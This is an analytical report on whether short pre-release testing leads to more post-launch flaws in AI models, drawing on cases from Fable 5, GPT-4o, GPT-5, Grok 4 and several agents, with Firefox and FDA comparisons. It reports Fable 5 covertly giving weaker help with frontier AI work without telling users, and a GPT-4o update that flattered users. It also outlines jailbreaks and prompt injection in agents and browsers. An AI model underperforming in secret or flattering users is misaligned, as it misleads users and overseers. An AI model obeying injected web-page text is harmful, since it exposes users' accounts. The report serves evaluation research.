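Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that partial jailbreaks existed and that an important evaluator hadn't finished testing. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak almost at once. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon's researchers were stress-testing the new model when they got it to give information that could be useful in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the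 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

At 1 p.m. on 12 June, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a source at the company told Axios. A letter sent at 5:21 p.m. barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

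Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that the flaw was narrow. In the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed, Fable 5 identified a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do that too. The company argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a flaw like this, new releases would practically stop.

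Some security experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the research, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026), security experts rejected the idea that Fable 5 gave attackers a unique advantage, because, they wrote, AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year.

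The government held that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities and that Anthropic had refused to deal with it. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had said no. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would not have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

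An administration official also told Axios that other models were not national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This partly answers Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5. A small hole in the safeguards is more worrying when the model behind them is more dangerous, because someone might widen it. But the official's claim doesn't show that Amazon had reached any ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic named the models it had compared, and an outside expert agreed with it, while the government's test results are not public. On the available evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this flaw was minor.

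The order is a poor measure of how serious the flaw was, because the government and Anthropic were already in conflict. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Yet a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the launch date several times and heard no objection.

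Anthropic's own marketing may not have helped. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus argues that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

### What changed before Fable 5 came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier to recognise the technique Amazon had used. The company says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

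Anthropic and a US official described the safeguards differently. The official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and that further fixes followed (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI considered the safeguards strong overall but still wanted this gap closed.

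On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have staff watch around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks.

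The controls lasted 18 days, more than twice as long as outside evaluators have typically had to test a model before launch. If the government had raised the same concerns in May, Anthropic could have trained the new classifier without withdrawing a product from customers.

Neither side had an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and considers four things:

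- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could learn about it

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the jailbreak scores 0 whatever the other answers are. Anthropic's example is a model that finds a famous software flaw. That would have been serious in 2021, before the flaw was public, but today every scanner detects it. By that rule and Anthropic's test results, Amazon's discovery would score 0. The government might reject both the rule and the results, and Anthropic proposed the scale only after the dispute had begun.

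0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI, counted 11 jailbreaks from its collection that worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, both of which stayed on sale throughout. These totals suggest that Fable 5 was better protected than the models customers had to use in its place, though they don't show how severe each jailbreak was, and 0DIN has an interest in the subject. Another researcher claimed early on to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic examined the examples and found that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information, according to Kovacs.

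Anthropic also had to undo one of its safeguards. At launch, Fable 5 could deliberately give weaker help with building frontier AI models without telling the user. Customers were furious, and by 11 June Anthropic had replaced this with a visible switch to an Opus model. More red-teaming wouldn't have prevented the complaints, because the safeguard was working as designed.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

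On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, encouraging their anger and endorsing impulsive decisions. Users noticed over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, three days after the rollout finished.

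OpenAI explained on 2 May that it had reviewed the update before release. It had run automated tests and safety checks, had experts try the model by hand, and given it to a small share of users to see whether they preferred it. Some experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated results looked good and the trial users liked the update, so OpenAI released it. It later called that decision wrong. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

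The flaw's severity is hard to grade because the update gave nobody a dangerous ability but reached a huge number of people, and OpenAI acknowledged a risk to users' mental health. The company added sycophancy to its launch tests and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its test metrics were good.

Running the same trial for another week might well have made the decision worse. People tend to enjoy flattery, at least at first, so a longer trial could have produced more approval. OpenAI needed to be willing to wait a few days while it worked out what was bothering its experts.

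### Jailbreaks and odd behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok 4

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming, and METR had already spent three weeks evaluating the model. By the next day, two security companies, NeuralTrust and SPLX, had reported that they could get past its safeguards. NeuralTrust got the model to give instructions for making an incendiary weapon. SPLX judged the model nearly unusable for businesses, but had tested it without the standing instructions that a business would normally add.

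Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they had a commercial reason to publish quickly and in strong terms. The information NeuralTrust obtained is also easy to find elsewhere. Neither report showed a way past the extra biology safeguards, where OpenAI had focused much of its effort. The failures were real but of low severity, and there is no confirmed fix specific to them.

Developers expect such failures. UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was much broader than these, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) considers all models vulnerable in principle. Another month of testing would have let OpenAI find and block more jailbreaks in GPT-5, but someone would still have found a new one soon after launch.

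xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, although Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said xAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities. Within about two days, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for the views of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, when they asked for its opinion on a divisive subject. A version of it also gave its surname as "Hitler". NeuralTrust reported a jailbreak two days after launch.

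On 15 July, six days after Grok 4's launch, xAI changed the model's instructions to fix two flaws that ordinary users had found by asking simple questions. The flaws were embarrassing rather than dangerous. xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found jokes about an earlier scandal. An older version of Grok had caused that scandal by praising Hitler in posts on X on 8 July, the day before Grok 4 came out, though people often blame Grok 4 for the posts.

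### Flaws in agents and browsers

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. Outside specialists, including UK AISI, had attacked its biology safeguards before launch. CAISI also had early access, which helped it learn how the system was built, and it then attacked the released version.

CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's attack succeeded about half the time. This was the most serious confirmed flaw of the seven because a victim could have lost control of real accounts. OpenAI fixed it within one business day of hearing about it. The discovery date is not public, but OpenAI disclosed the flaw on 12 September, 57 days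 after launch.

CAISI's attack combined ordinary software bugs with a weakness in how the AI agent behaved. A tester who studied only the code might have thought the bugs were harmless, as CAISI's engineers did at first.

Google released Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs on a programmer's computer, on 25 June 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported that an attacker could make it run harmful commands without the programmer noticing. Google initially gave the report a low priority, then raised it to the highest, and released a fix on 25 July, 28 days after the report.

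It took longer for anyone to report a serious flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Perplexity released it to a limited group of customers on 9 July 2025, and Brave, a rival browser company, reported the flaw 16 days later. Comet could treat text on a web page as instructions from its user, which might let an attacker reach the user's email or other accounts. Perplexity responded within two days, but its fix was incomplete. Brave published its findings on 20 August, believing a later fix had worked, but then found that the problem was still not fully solved.

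There is no confirmed figure for how long Google or Perplexity had tested either product's security before launch.

There is also no confirmed case of similar severity among the flagship models released in autumn 2026, though some have been out for only a few weeks. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, but critical is the top level of its draft scale, and the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would have fallen far below that level.

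### Which flaws would a longer review have caught?

| Release | Time from launch to discovery | Main cause | Would a longer window have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 days at most | Not enough time, in part | Probably, but Anthropic might have launched anyway |
| GPT-4o update | About 2 days | A warning overruled | Not by itself |
| ChatGPT Agent | No confirmed date | A product feature outside the model review | Probably, with access to the finished product |
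| GPT-5 | 1 day | A known weakness that the developer accepted | Some jailbreaks, but not all |
| Grok 4 | About 2 days | A test that nobody seems to have designed | Probably, with a few days of ordinary use |
| Gemini CLI | 2 days | A product feature outside the model review | Only if the extra time went to product security |
| Comet | 16 days | A product feature outside the model review | Only if the extra time went to product security |

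Some of these causes overlap. For example, the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update could also be blamed on OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy. But its experts had noticed the problem without one, so overruling their warning was the more direct cause.

Fable 5 is the case where it is hardest to judge whether more testing time would have helped. Amazon's researchers needed at most two days to find the jailbreak, so they would probably have found it before launch if they had received the final version a week earlier. UK AISI would also have had time to finish its work. But Anthropic already knew about partial jailbreaks and considered them acceptable, so it might have treated Amazon's the same way and still launched on 9 June. The main benefit of more time would have been that Anthropic and the government could have had their argument in private.

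ChatGPT Agent is the best evidence for a longer testing window. The evaluator that found the flaw already had early access and understood the system, but it apparently didn't have enough time with the finished product before launch. OpenAI needed only one business day for the fix, so even a short delay could have been enough to find and fix the flaw before release.

The speed of most of these discoveries also suggests that the number of people testing matters as much as the number of days. If a million people each spend ten minutes with a new model on its first day, they use it for about 167,000 hours, more than 30 times the red-teaming OpenAI announced for GPT-5. Five evaluators working an extra week would add about 200 hours. Most of the million wouldn't be trying to break the model, but Grok 4's users found flaws without trying to. For flaws that turn up in ordinary use, a developer would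 learn more from a limited release to many people, with the option of halting it, than from giving the same small team another week.

Large numbers of users are less useful for finding flaws like the one in ChatGPT Agent, which few users would have the skill to spot and a criminal could exploit unnoticed. Finding such flaws requires security specialists who can attack the whole product before outsiders have access to it.

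## Did shorter review lead to more flaws after release?

There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether shorter reviews have led to more flaws after release. Only one model, GPT-5, has both a documented outside testing window and a well-documented flaw soon after launch. Better measurements exist for related questions. UK AISI has timed how long its experts take to break a model's safeguards, and researchers have studied what happened when Firefox sped up its releases and when American drug reviewers worked to deadlines.

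### How much extra testing should help

A simple model with made-up numbers shows what to look for. Suppose an AI system has ten flaws, and testers need an average of *T* hours to find any one of them. If their chance of finding it is the same in every hour, then *H* hours of testing will find it with probability

*P* = 1 − exp(−*H*/*T*)

Suppose *T* is 500 hours and the developer fixes every flaw its testers find. After 1,000 hours of testing, each flaw has a 13.5% chance of having gone undetected, so about 1.4 of the ten remain on average. After only 250 hours, about 6.1 remain. After launch, users probe the system for a total of 1,000 hours a day.

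| | 250 hours of testing | 1,000 hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of flaws left at launch | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Chance that users find at least one on the first day | 99.9% | 71% |
| Average number users find on the first day | 5.2 | 1.2 |

Four times as much testing removes more than three quarters of the flaws that would otherwise have reached the public. But with or without the extra testing, someone will probably announce a flaw within a day of release, so the time to the first jailbreak is a poor measure of how well a company tested its model. The number and seriousness of the flaws, taken together, are a much better measure.

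Some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose instead that five of the ten take an average of 50 hours each to find and the other five take 5,000. After 250 hours, testers have found nearly all the easy ones, and about 4.8 flaws remain. After 1,000 hours, 4.1 remain. Testers now find less than one flaw in the extra 750 hours, compared with almost five in the earlier example. Those hours could still be worth it if the hard flaws are the dangerous ones, as with the flaw in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take over a user's accounts.

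The formula can overestimate how much testing helps. It assumes that testers look in the right place, but the tests of the GPT-4o update didn't measure flattery, so more hours of them would not have found it. It also assumes that the developer fixes what it finds, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing about partial jailbreaks. The formula can also underestimate the value of longer testing, because testers learn as they go and may find flaws faster in their third week than in their first.

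There is also no fixed number of jailbreaks, because an attacker can always reword a request. Blocking one may leave countless others. If so, testing helps mainly by making the next jailbreak harder to find, which raises *T* in the formula but does little to reduce the number of flaws.

### Matching testing windows with flaws

Ten models have a usable figure for how long outside testers had, and seven releases have a well-documented flaw. Only GPT-5 is in both groups.

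| Release | Testing on record before launch | First well-documented flaw after launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR, three weeks; 5,000 hours of red-teaming | Jailbreak, 1 day |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours of bug bounty, nearly all on another model; no confirmed window | Jailbreak, 2 days at most |
| GPT-4o update | Expert checks and a user trial; no confirmed length | Flattery, about 2 days |
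| ChatGPT Agent | Outside attacks on its biology safeguards; no confirmed window | Account takeover, no confirmed date |
| Grok 4 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; no confirmed window | Odd behaviour, about 2 days |
| Gemini CLI | No confirmed figure | Hidden commands, 2 days |
| Comet | No confirmed figure | Obeying text on web pages, 16 days |
| Nine other models | Windows of 3 to 21 days | No confirmed date |

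UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, and outsiders have surely jailbroken the other eight models in the last row since their release. But without a comparable record of what they found and when, we can't use the nine review windows to tell whether shorter review led to more flaws.

GPT-5 had the longest documented testing window of the ten, and a jailbreak was public by the day after its release. The testing may still have been useful. METR spent its three weeks studying what the model could do on its own, so it had little reason to look for the kind of jailbreak that NeuralTrust reported. miclchen also lists a two-week red-teaming exercise on prompt injection, which is closer but still a different kind of attack. Matching a flaw with a testing window requires knowing that the testers were looking for that kind of flaw.

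Fable 5's bounty has a similar problem, since most participants attacked Opus 4.8. In both cases, thousands of hours of work before launch didn't prevent an early jailbreak, but neither case shows how many more jailbreaks there would have been with less work.

The cases are also a biased sample, because people wrote about these releases when something went wrong. Even if all of them had followed a short review, that would prove little without knowing how many releases with short reviews went well. Comet's flaw took the longest to surface, but Perplexity had released Comet only to a limited group, so having few users explains the delay as well as careful testing does.

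### Other reasons for differences in reported flaws

Even a complete list of review times and flaws would be hard to interpret, because a product with hundreds of millions of users gets far more scrutiny than one with a waiting list. The more widely used product will have more known flaws even if both are equally safe.

Capability is a more difficult confounder because it affects both review length and the number of flaws reported. Developers tend to test their most capable models longest, and attackers have the most reason to target those models. Longer reviews could therefore be associated with more reported flaws even if every extra week of testing made a model safer.

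The quality of a model's safeguards could create the opposite bias. A company that spends heavily on safeguards may also give evaluators more time, and the safeguards' effect would then be attributed to the longer testing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) supports separating capability from safeguards in any such analysis. The institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources a company puts into them.

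Rewards and publicity change what people report without making the model any weaker. A generous bounty may bring in reports of flaws that researchers would otherwise have ignored, and security vendors can win customers by breaking a famous model on its first day. Companies' silence about their testing also distorts the evidence, because the releases that would best show whether shorter review leads to more flaws may be the ones with no published testing period.

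Changes in detection can also hide a real change in review quality. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009, found that regulators eventually withdrew 4.2% of them, with no difference between the four five-year periods. Between 1998 and 2011, reports of adverse reactions rose by 799%, while prescriptions rose by only 107%. If doctors and regulators had become better at spotting harm, a constant withdrawal rate might mean that fewer bad drugs were being caught early, or that reviews before approval had become less strict in some other way. Telling these explanations apart would require the regulator's internal documents.

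The same problem is more severe in AI. The number of users, the skill of attackers and the tools they use have all grown quickly, so the trend in reported jailbreaks since 2023 wouldn't show whether testing got worse or kept up.

### How long experts need to break a model

UK AISI's measurements avoid some of these problems because its own experts attack the systems and record how long it takes. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer requests about biological misuse.

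The expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

This is encouraging, but it rests on one search per system. If search times vary as the formula above assumes, a measured 40-fold difference is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from just above 1 to well over 1,000. The newer system may also have had much better safeguards, or someone may just happen to have already published a way into the older one.

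The improvement was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the same model could be much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. Open-weight models were especially vulnerable, since anyone with the weights can easily remove the refusals. By the time of the report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Later results are hard to add to this trend. The institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours in 2026, but that test concerned hacking, where safeguards are usually weaker than in biology, so it doesn't mean that safeguards stopped improving after the seven-hour result.

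It's also unclear whether longer testing contributed to the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours. The institute doesn't name the two systems, so outsiders can't compare how long evaluators had with each. It points to new layers of defence, such as classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, and to companies' work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. Some of that work is testing, but much of it happens between launches.

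Better safeguards make a test of fixed length less informative. If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find on average, an evaluator with 40 hours will almost certainly find one. If stronger safeguards make the search take 40 times as long, or 280 hours on average, the same evaluator has only a 13% chance. A week without a successful jailbreak would then be weak evidence that a determined attacker couldn't find one in a month. Companies that improve their safeguards therefore need longer tests to show the improvement.

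Some direct evidence also suggests that more time reveals more of what a model can do. The institute's staff spent two weeks improving the software that lets a model carry out hacking tasks, using a separate set of tasks for practice. The same base model then did better on the institute's main hacking tests than with the previous best software.

Results from software engineering fit this finding. On SWE-bench, a public set of programming tasks, the best outside software raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal setup in late 2024. This advantage had shrunk by 2025, although the institute couldn't tell whether the change would last. An evaluator with a week to test a new model would usually lack such improvements, because developers build many of them after launch. This supports the claim that short tests underestimate capability, but it doesn't show that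 companies would have released safer products if they had known what their models could do.

### Firefox's move to six-week releases

Browser makers faced a similar question 15 years ago. Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major version of Firefox about once a year. It then switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google Chrome. Because the product and most of the staff stayed the same, researchers could compare Firefox before and after the switch.

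*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) studied Firefox versions from 2010 and 2011, including two major versions from before the switch to rapid releases and five from after it. Versions that stay current for longer collect more bug reports, so the researchers divided the number of bugs reported after each release by the length of its release cycle. Neither this rate (*p* = 0.3) nor the number of crashes per day (*p* = 0.73) differed significantly between slow and rapid releases.

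However, rapid-release versions ran for less time before crashing, and the difference was far too large to be chance. Khomh and colleagues couldn't tell whether Mozilla's quality control had worsened or a few serious bugs had caused the difference. Mozilla fixed bugs faster after the switch, in a median of 6 days compared with 16. But it fixed a smaller share of the bugs reported during testing, and the researchers suspected that staff were getting more reports than they could handle in a short cycle.

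The study found no significant difference in bugs, but it covered so few major versions that it could easily have missed a moderate increase. It also counted only bugs linked to crashes, so it would have missed a security hole that never crashed the browser.

*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) looked at security directly by comparing two editions of Mozilla's browser over the same period. After the switch, Mozilla kept a slower edition for large organisations alongside the rapid one, with important fixes but no new features for about a year. Each new version of the rapid edition added an average of 290,000 lines of code, while a typical update to the slower one added about 4,700.

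Despite all that new code, the rapid edition had only slightly more known vulnerabilities than the slow edition, 465 compared with 420. Of the 465, 420 also affected the slow edition, so about 90% were in older code that the two editions shared. Only five of the other 45 came from code that was new in the version current when Mozilla disclosed them.

Firefox as a whole averaged 22 disclosed vulnerabilities every six weeks before the switch to rapid releases and 30 afterward, though the numbers varied widely from one period to the next. Clark and colleagues don't blame rapid releases, because most of the flaws were in older code. They argue that attackers need time to learn new code, and that frequent changes keep forcing them to start again.

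This explanation fits the data, but the new code may have contained many vulnerabilities that nobody had found yet. The researchers could count only disclosed flaws, and a criminal who found a flaw would have had good reason to keep it secret.

The time attackers need to learn a new system probably doesn't protect AI safeguards much. Someone who wants to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't need to study its code and can start with prompts that worked on the previous model, which helps explain why jailbreaks appear within a day or two. Attackers may need longer to understand new features around the model, such as a browser agent's handling of passwords, so these features are closer to the Firefox case.

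Old flaws matter for AI too, as Trajectory Labs showed when it adapted an older jailbreak to Fable 5's launch safeguards. If most weaknesses carry over from one version to the next, a company may reduce flaws more by fixing persistent ones than by testing each new release for longer.

A more basic reason not to use Firefox to defend week-long AI tests is that Mozilla released a version every six weeks but tested each one for twelve. After six weeks of development, each version spent six weeks being stabilised and six in beta, while work on later versions continued in parallel. This was much shorter than under the old system, when a version could spend up to a year in each of two test phases, but still far longer than most outside evaluators get with an AI model.

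Mozilla also widened the audience about tenfold at each stage, from roughly 100,000 people for the earliest test version to a million for the next, 10 million for the beta and more than 100 million for the finished browser. The Firefox studies suggest that a company can release often without a large loss of quality if it keeps a long, overlapping series of tests, but they offer little evidence about what happens when a company shortens the tests.

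A regular release schedule can even improve reviews. *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post by someone who worked on Firefox's security, argues that developers felt less pressure to rush in unfinished features when the next release was only six weeks away. Security reviews also happened earlier and more consistently, because the team no longer had to do twenty in one month. This is one person's judgement, but it is sensible. It applies less well to outside AI evaluators, who can face launches from four companies within eight days.

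### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug review is a closer parallel to safety testing under time pressure. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies in return for meeting targets for how quickly it reviews new drugs. By 2008, it aimed to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. The targets were not legally binding, but Congress considered the FDA's record when deciding whether to renew the fees, which covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs.

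Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, led a 2008 study of 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the FDA approved 97 of them within two months of the deadline. About 14% of those drugs later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or needed a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

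The FDA disputed the result, saying its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, said the deadlines were only "guidelines" and the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready. A spokesperson added that managers were allowed to miss a deadline if necessary.

Carpenter corrected his data a few months later. He admitted that he had left out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures.

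| | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs |
| Corrected study | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

A gap as large as the corrected one would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But it depends on few troubled drugs, roughly 13 approved near the deadline and 11 or 12 others. The argument over approval dates therefore matters, because if Carpenter had wrongly placed just four of these drugs near the deadline, the true rates would be about 11% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

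*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up study, covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. It found that decisions piled up just before deadlines and that approvals made then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. One possible reason, suggested by records of the FDA's advisory committees, is that deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when officials settle what the label should say and how to manage the remaining risks.

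In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 study, saying it contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and adding those variables, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also written to the journal about the 2008 study, so this wasn't a neutral check. Still, Carpenter's first dataset did contain errors, and a finding that disappears under reasonable changes to the analysis is a weak basis for policy.

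Drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, but they may argue until the last week about one with worrying side effects. Such drugs would have more problems later even if the deadline did not affect the quality of the decision. Carpenter himself warned that nobody could point to a single drug and say that two more months would have made the difference.

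The drug studies also measure the effect of deadlines, not of short reviews. A drug approved just before a 10-month deadline has had a longer review than one approved after five months. If Carpenter is right, the danger comes from having to finish by a fixed date, however long the review is. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-4o, when it squeezed its tests into a week before a launch date its leaders had already set.

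The comparison with AI has other limits. FDA reviewers study the results of long clinical trials, and the agency can refuse approval. Outside evaluators of AI models usually have to produce the evidence themselves in about a week, and they can't stop a launch. Time pressure could therefore do more damage in AI, but evaluators' findings may also have less influence on what the company does. Carpenter thought that Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on hiring reviewers, and an AI company could likewise pay for more testers when it can't give them more time.

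### What data would answer the question

Charnock and colleagues expect longer evaluations to miss fewer dangerous abilities and raise fewer false alarms. To test that, researchers would first need comparable records for every release. Developers would have to publish how many days and hours each evaluator spent testing the final version, what access it had and what kinds of flaw it was looking for. Without this information, the length of an outside testing window is almost useless for explaining a particular flaw, as GPT-5 shows.

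Researchers would also need a standard way to count flaws after launch. An independent team could spend, say, 200 hours attacking every new model, without knowing how long anyone had tested it before release. It would count the separate flaws it found and grade them on a common scale, perhaps a version of the one Anthropic has drafted for jailbreaks. Because every model would get the same amount of attention, differences in users, bounties and publicity would matter much less. Developers would have to keep old versions available, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, so that others could repeat the work.

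Companies would still give more time to their riskiest models, so the most convincing study would assign the extra time at random. Each participating developer could give outside evaluators its usual window for some randomly chosen releases and the European code's 20 business days for the rest, so that no model would get less testing than it does now. AEF-1, as miclchen quotes it, describes 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

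Such a trial would need many releases. Suppose models with the usual window have an average of six flaws that the independent team can find, and the longer window reduces this to four. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 20 releases in each group, or more if the number of flaws varies greatly between models. At Anthropic's recent rate of one model every 30 days, 40 releases would take more than three years. If all seven developers in Segreto's count took part, their flagships alone would provide that many in about 11 months, but they would all have to agree to delay half their launches.

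A quicker experiment would use planted flaws. A developer could put 20 known weaknesses into a private copy of a model, which would not put the public at risk, and give it to several equally skilled teams for different lengths of time. If one team found five of them in 80 hours, the formula at the start would put *T* at about 280 hours and predict that 320 hours would uncover about 14. Comparing that with what other teams found in 320 hours would show whether extra weeks bring steady gains or quickly stop helping. The main drawback is that planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

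Having two teams test the same finished model separately could also help estimate how many natural flaws remain. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four are left. This estimate is usually too low for software, and probably would be for AI, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones.

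Events outside the companies' control may provide some evidence without an experiment. The White House's short-lived request that British testers wait could have reduced outside testing for reasons unrelated to how safe each model was. That would make it useful to researchers, but it affected only a few releases.

All of these designs would also need a record of whether the company fixed each flaw that testers reported, accepted it or postponed the release. More testing can't reduce flaws if the company launches despite testers' concerns, as OpenAI did after its experts felt that something was off with the GPT-4o update. With this record, researchers could tell whether testers had too little time to find a flaw or the company lacked the time or will to fix it.

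The EU's AI Office is best placed to start collecting this information, because companies that have signed the code of practice must already report both evaluators' time and serious incidents to it. Serious incidents are much rarer than jailbreaks, so the office would need years of reports, or broader reporting requirements, to compare short reviews with long ones.
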